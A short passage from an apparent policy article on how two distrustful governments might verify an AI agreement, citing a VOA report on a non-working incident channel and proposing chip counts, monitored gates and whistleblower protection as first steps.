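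The optimistic estimate depends on an effort that neither government has announced. VOA reported that by mid-November the two countries' incident channel was not yet working and their senior officials were still mostly contacting each other directly. A shared data centre for each other's most valuable secrets would be far harder to agree on. If Amodei is right that AI agents could become extremely dangerous within a year of his September essay, the full system would come too late, and the two governments would have to start with chip counts, monitored gates and protection for whistleblowers.

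Research on the rest could still start now. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the United States speed up this research so that countries that distrust each other could make an agreement if they needed one.
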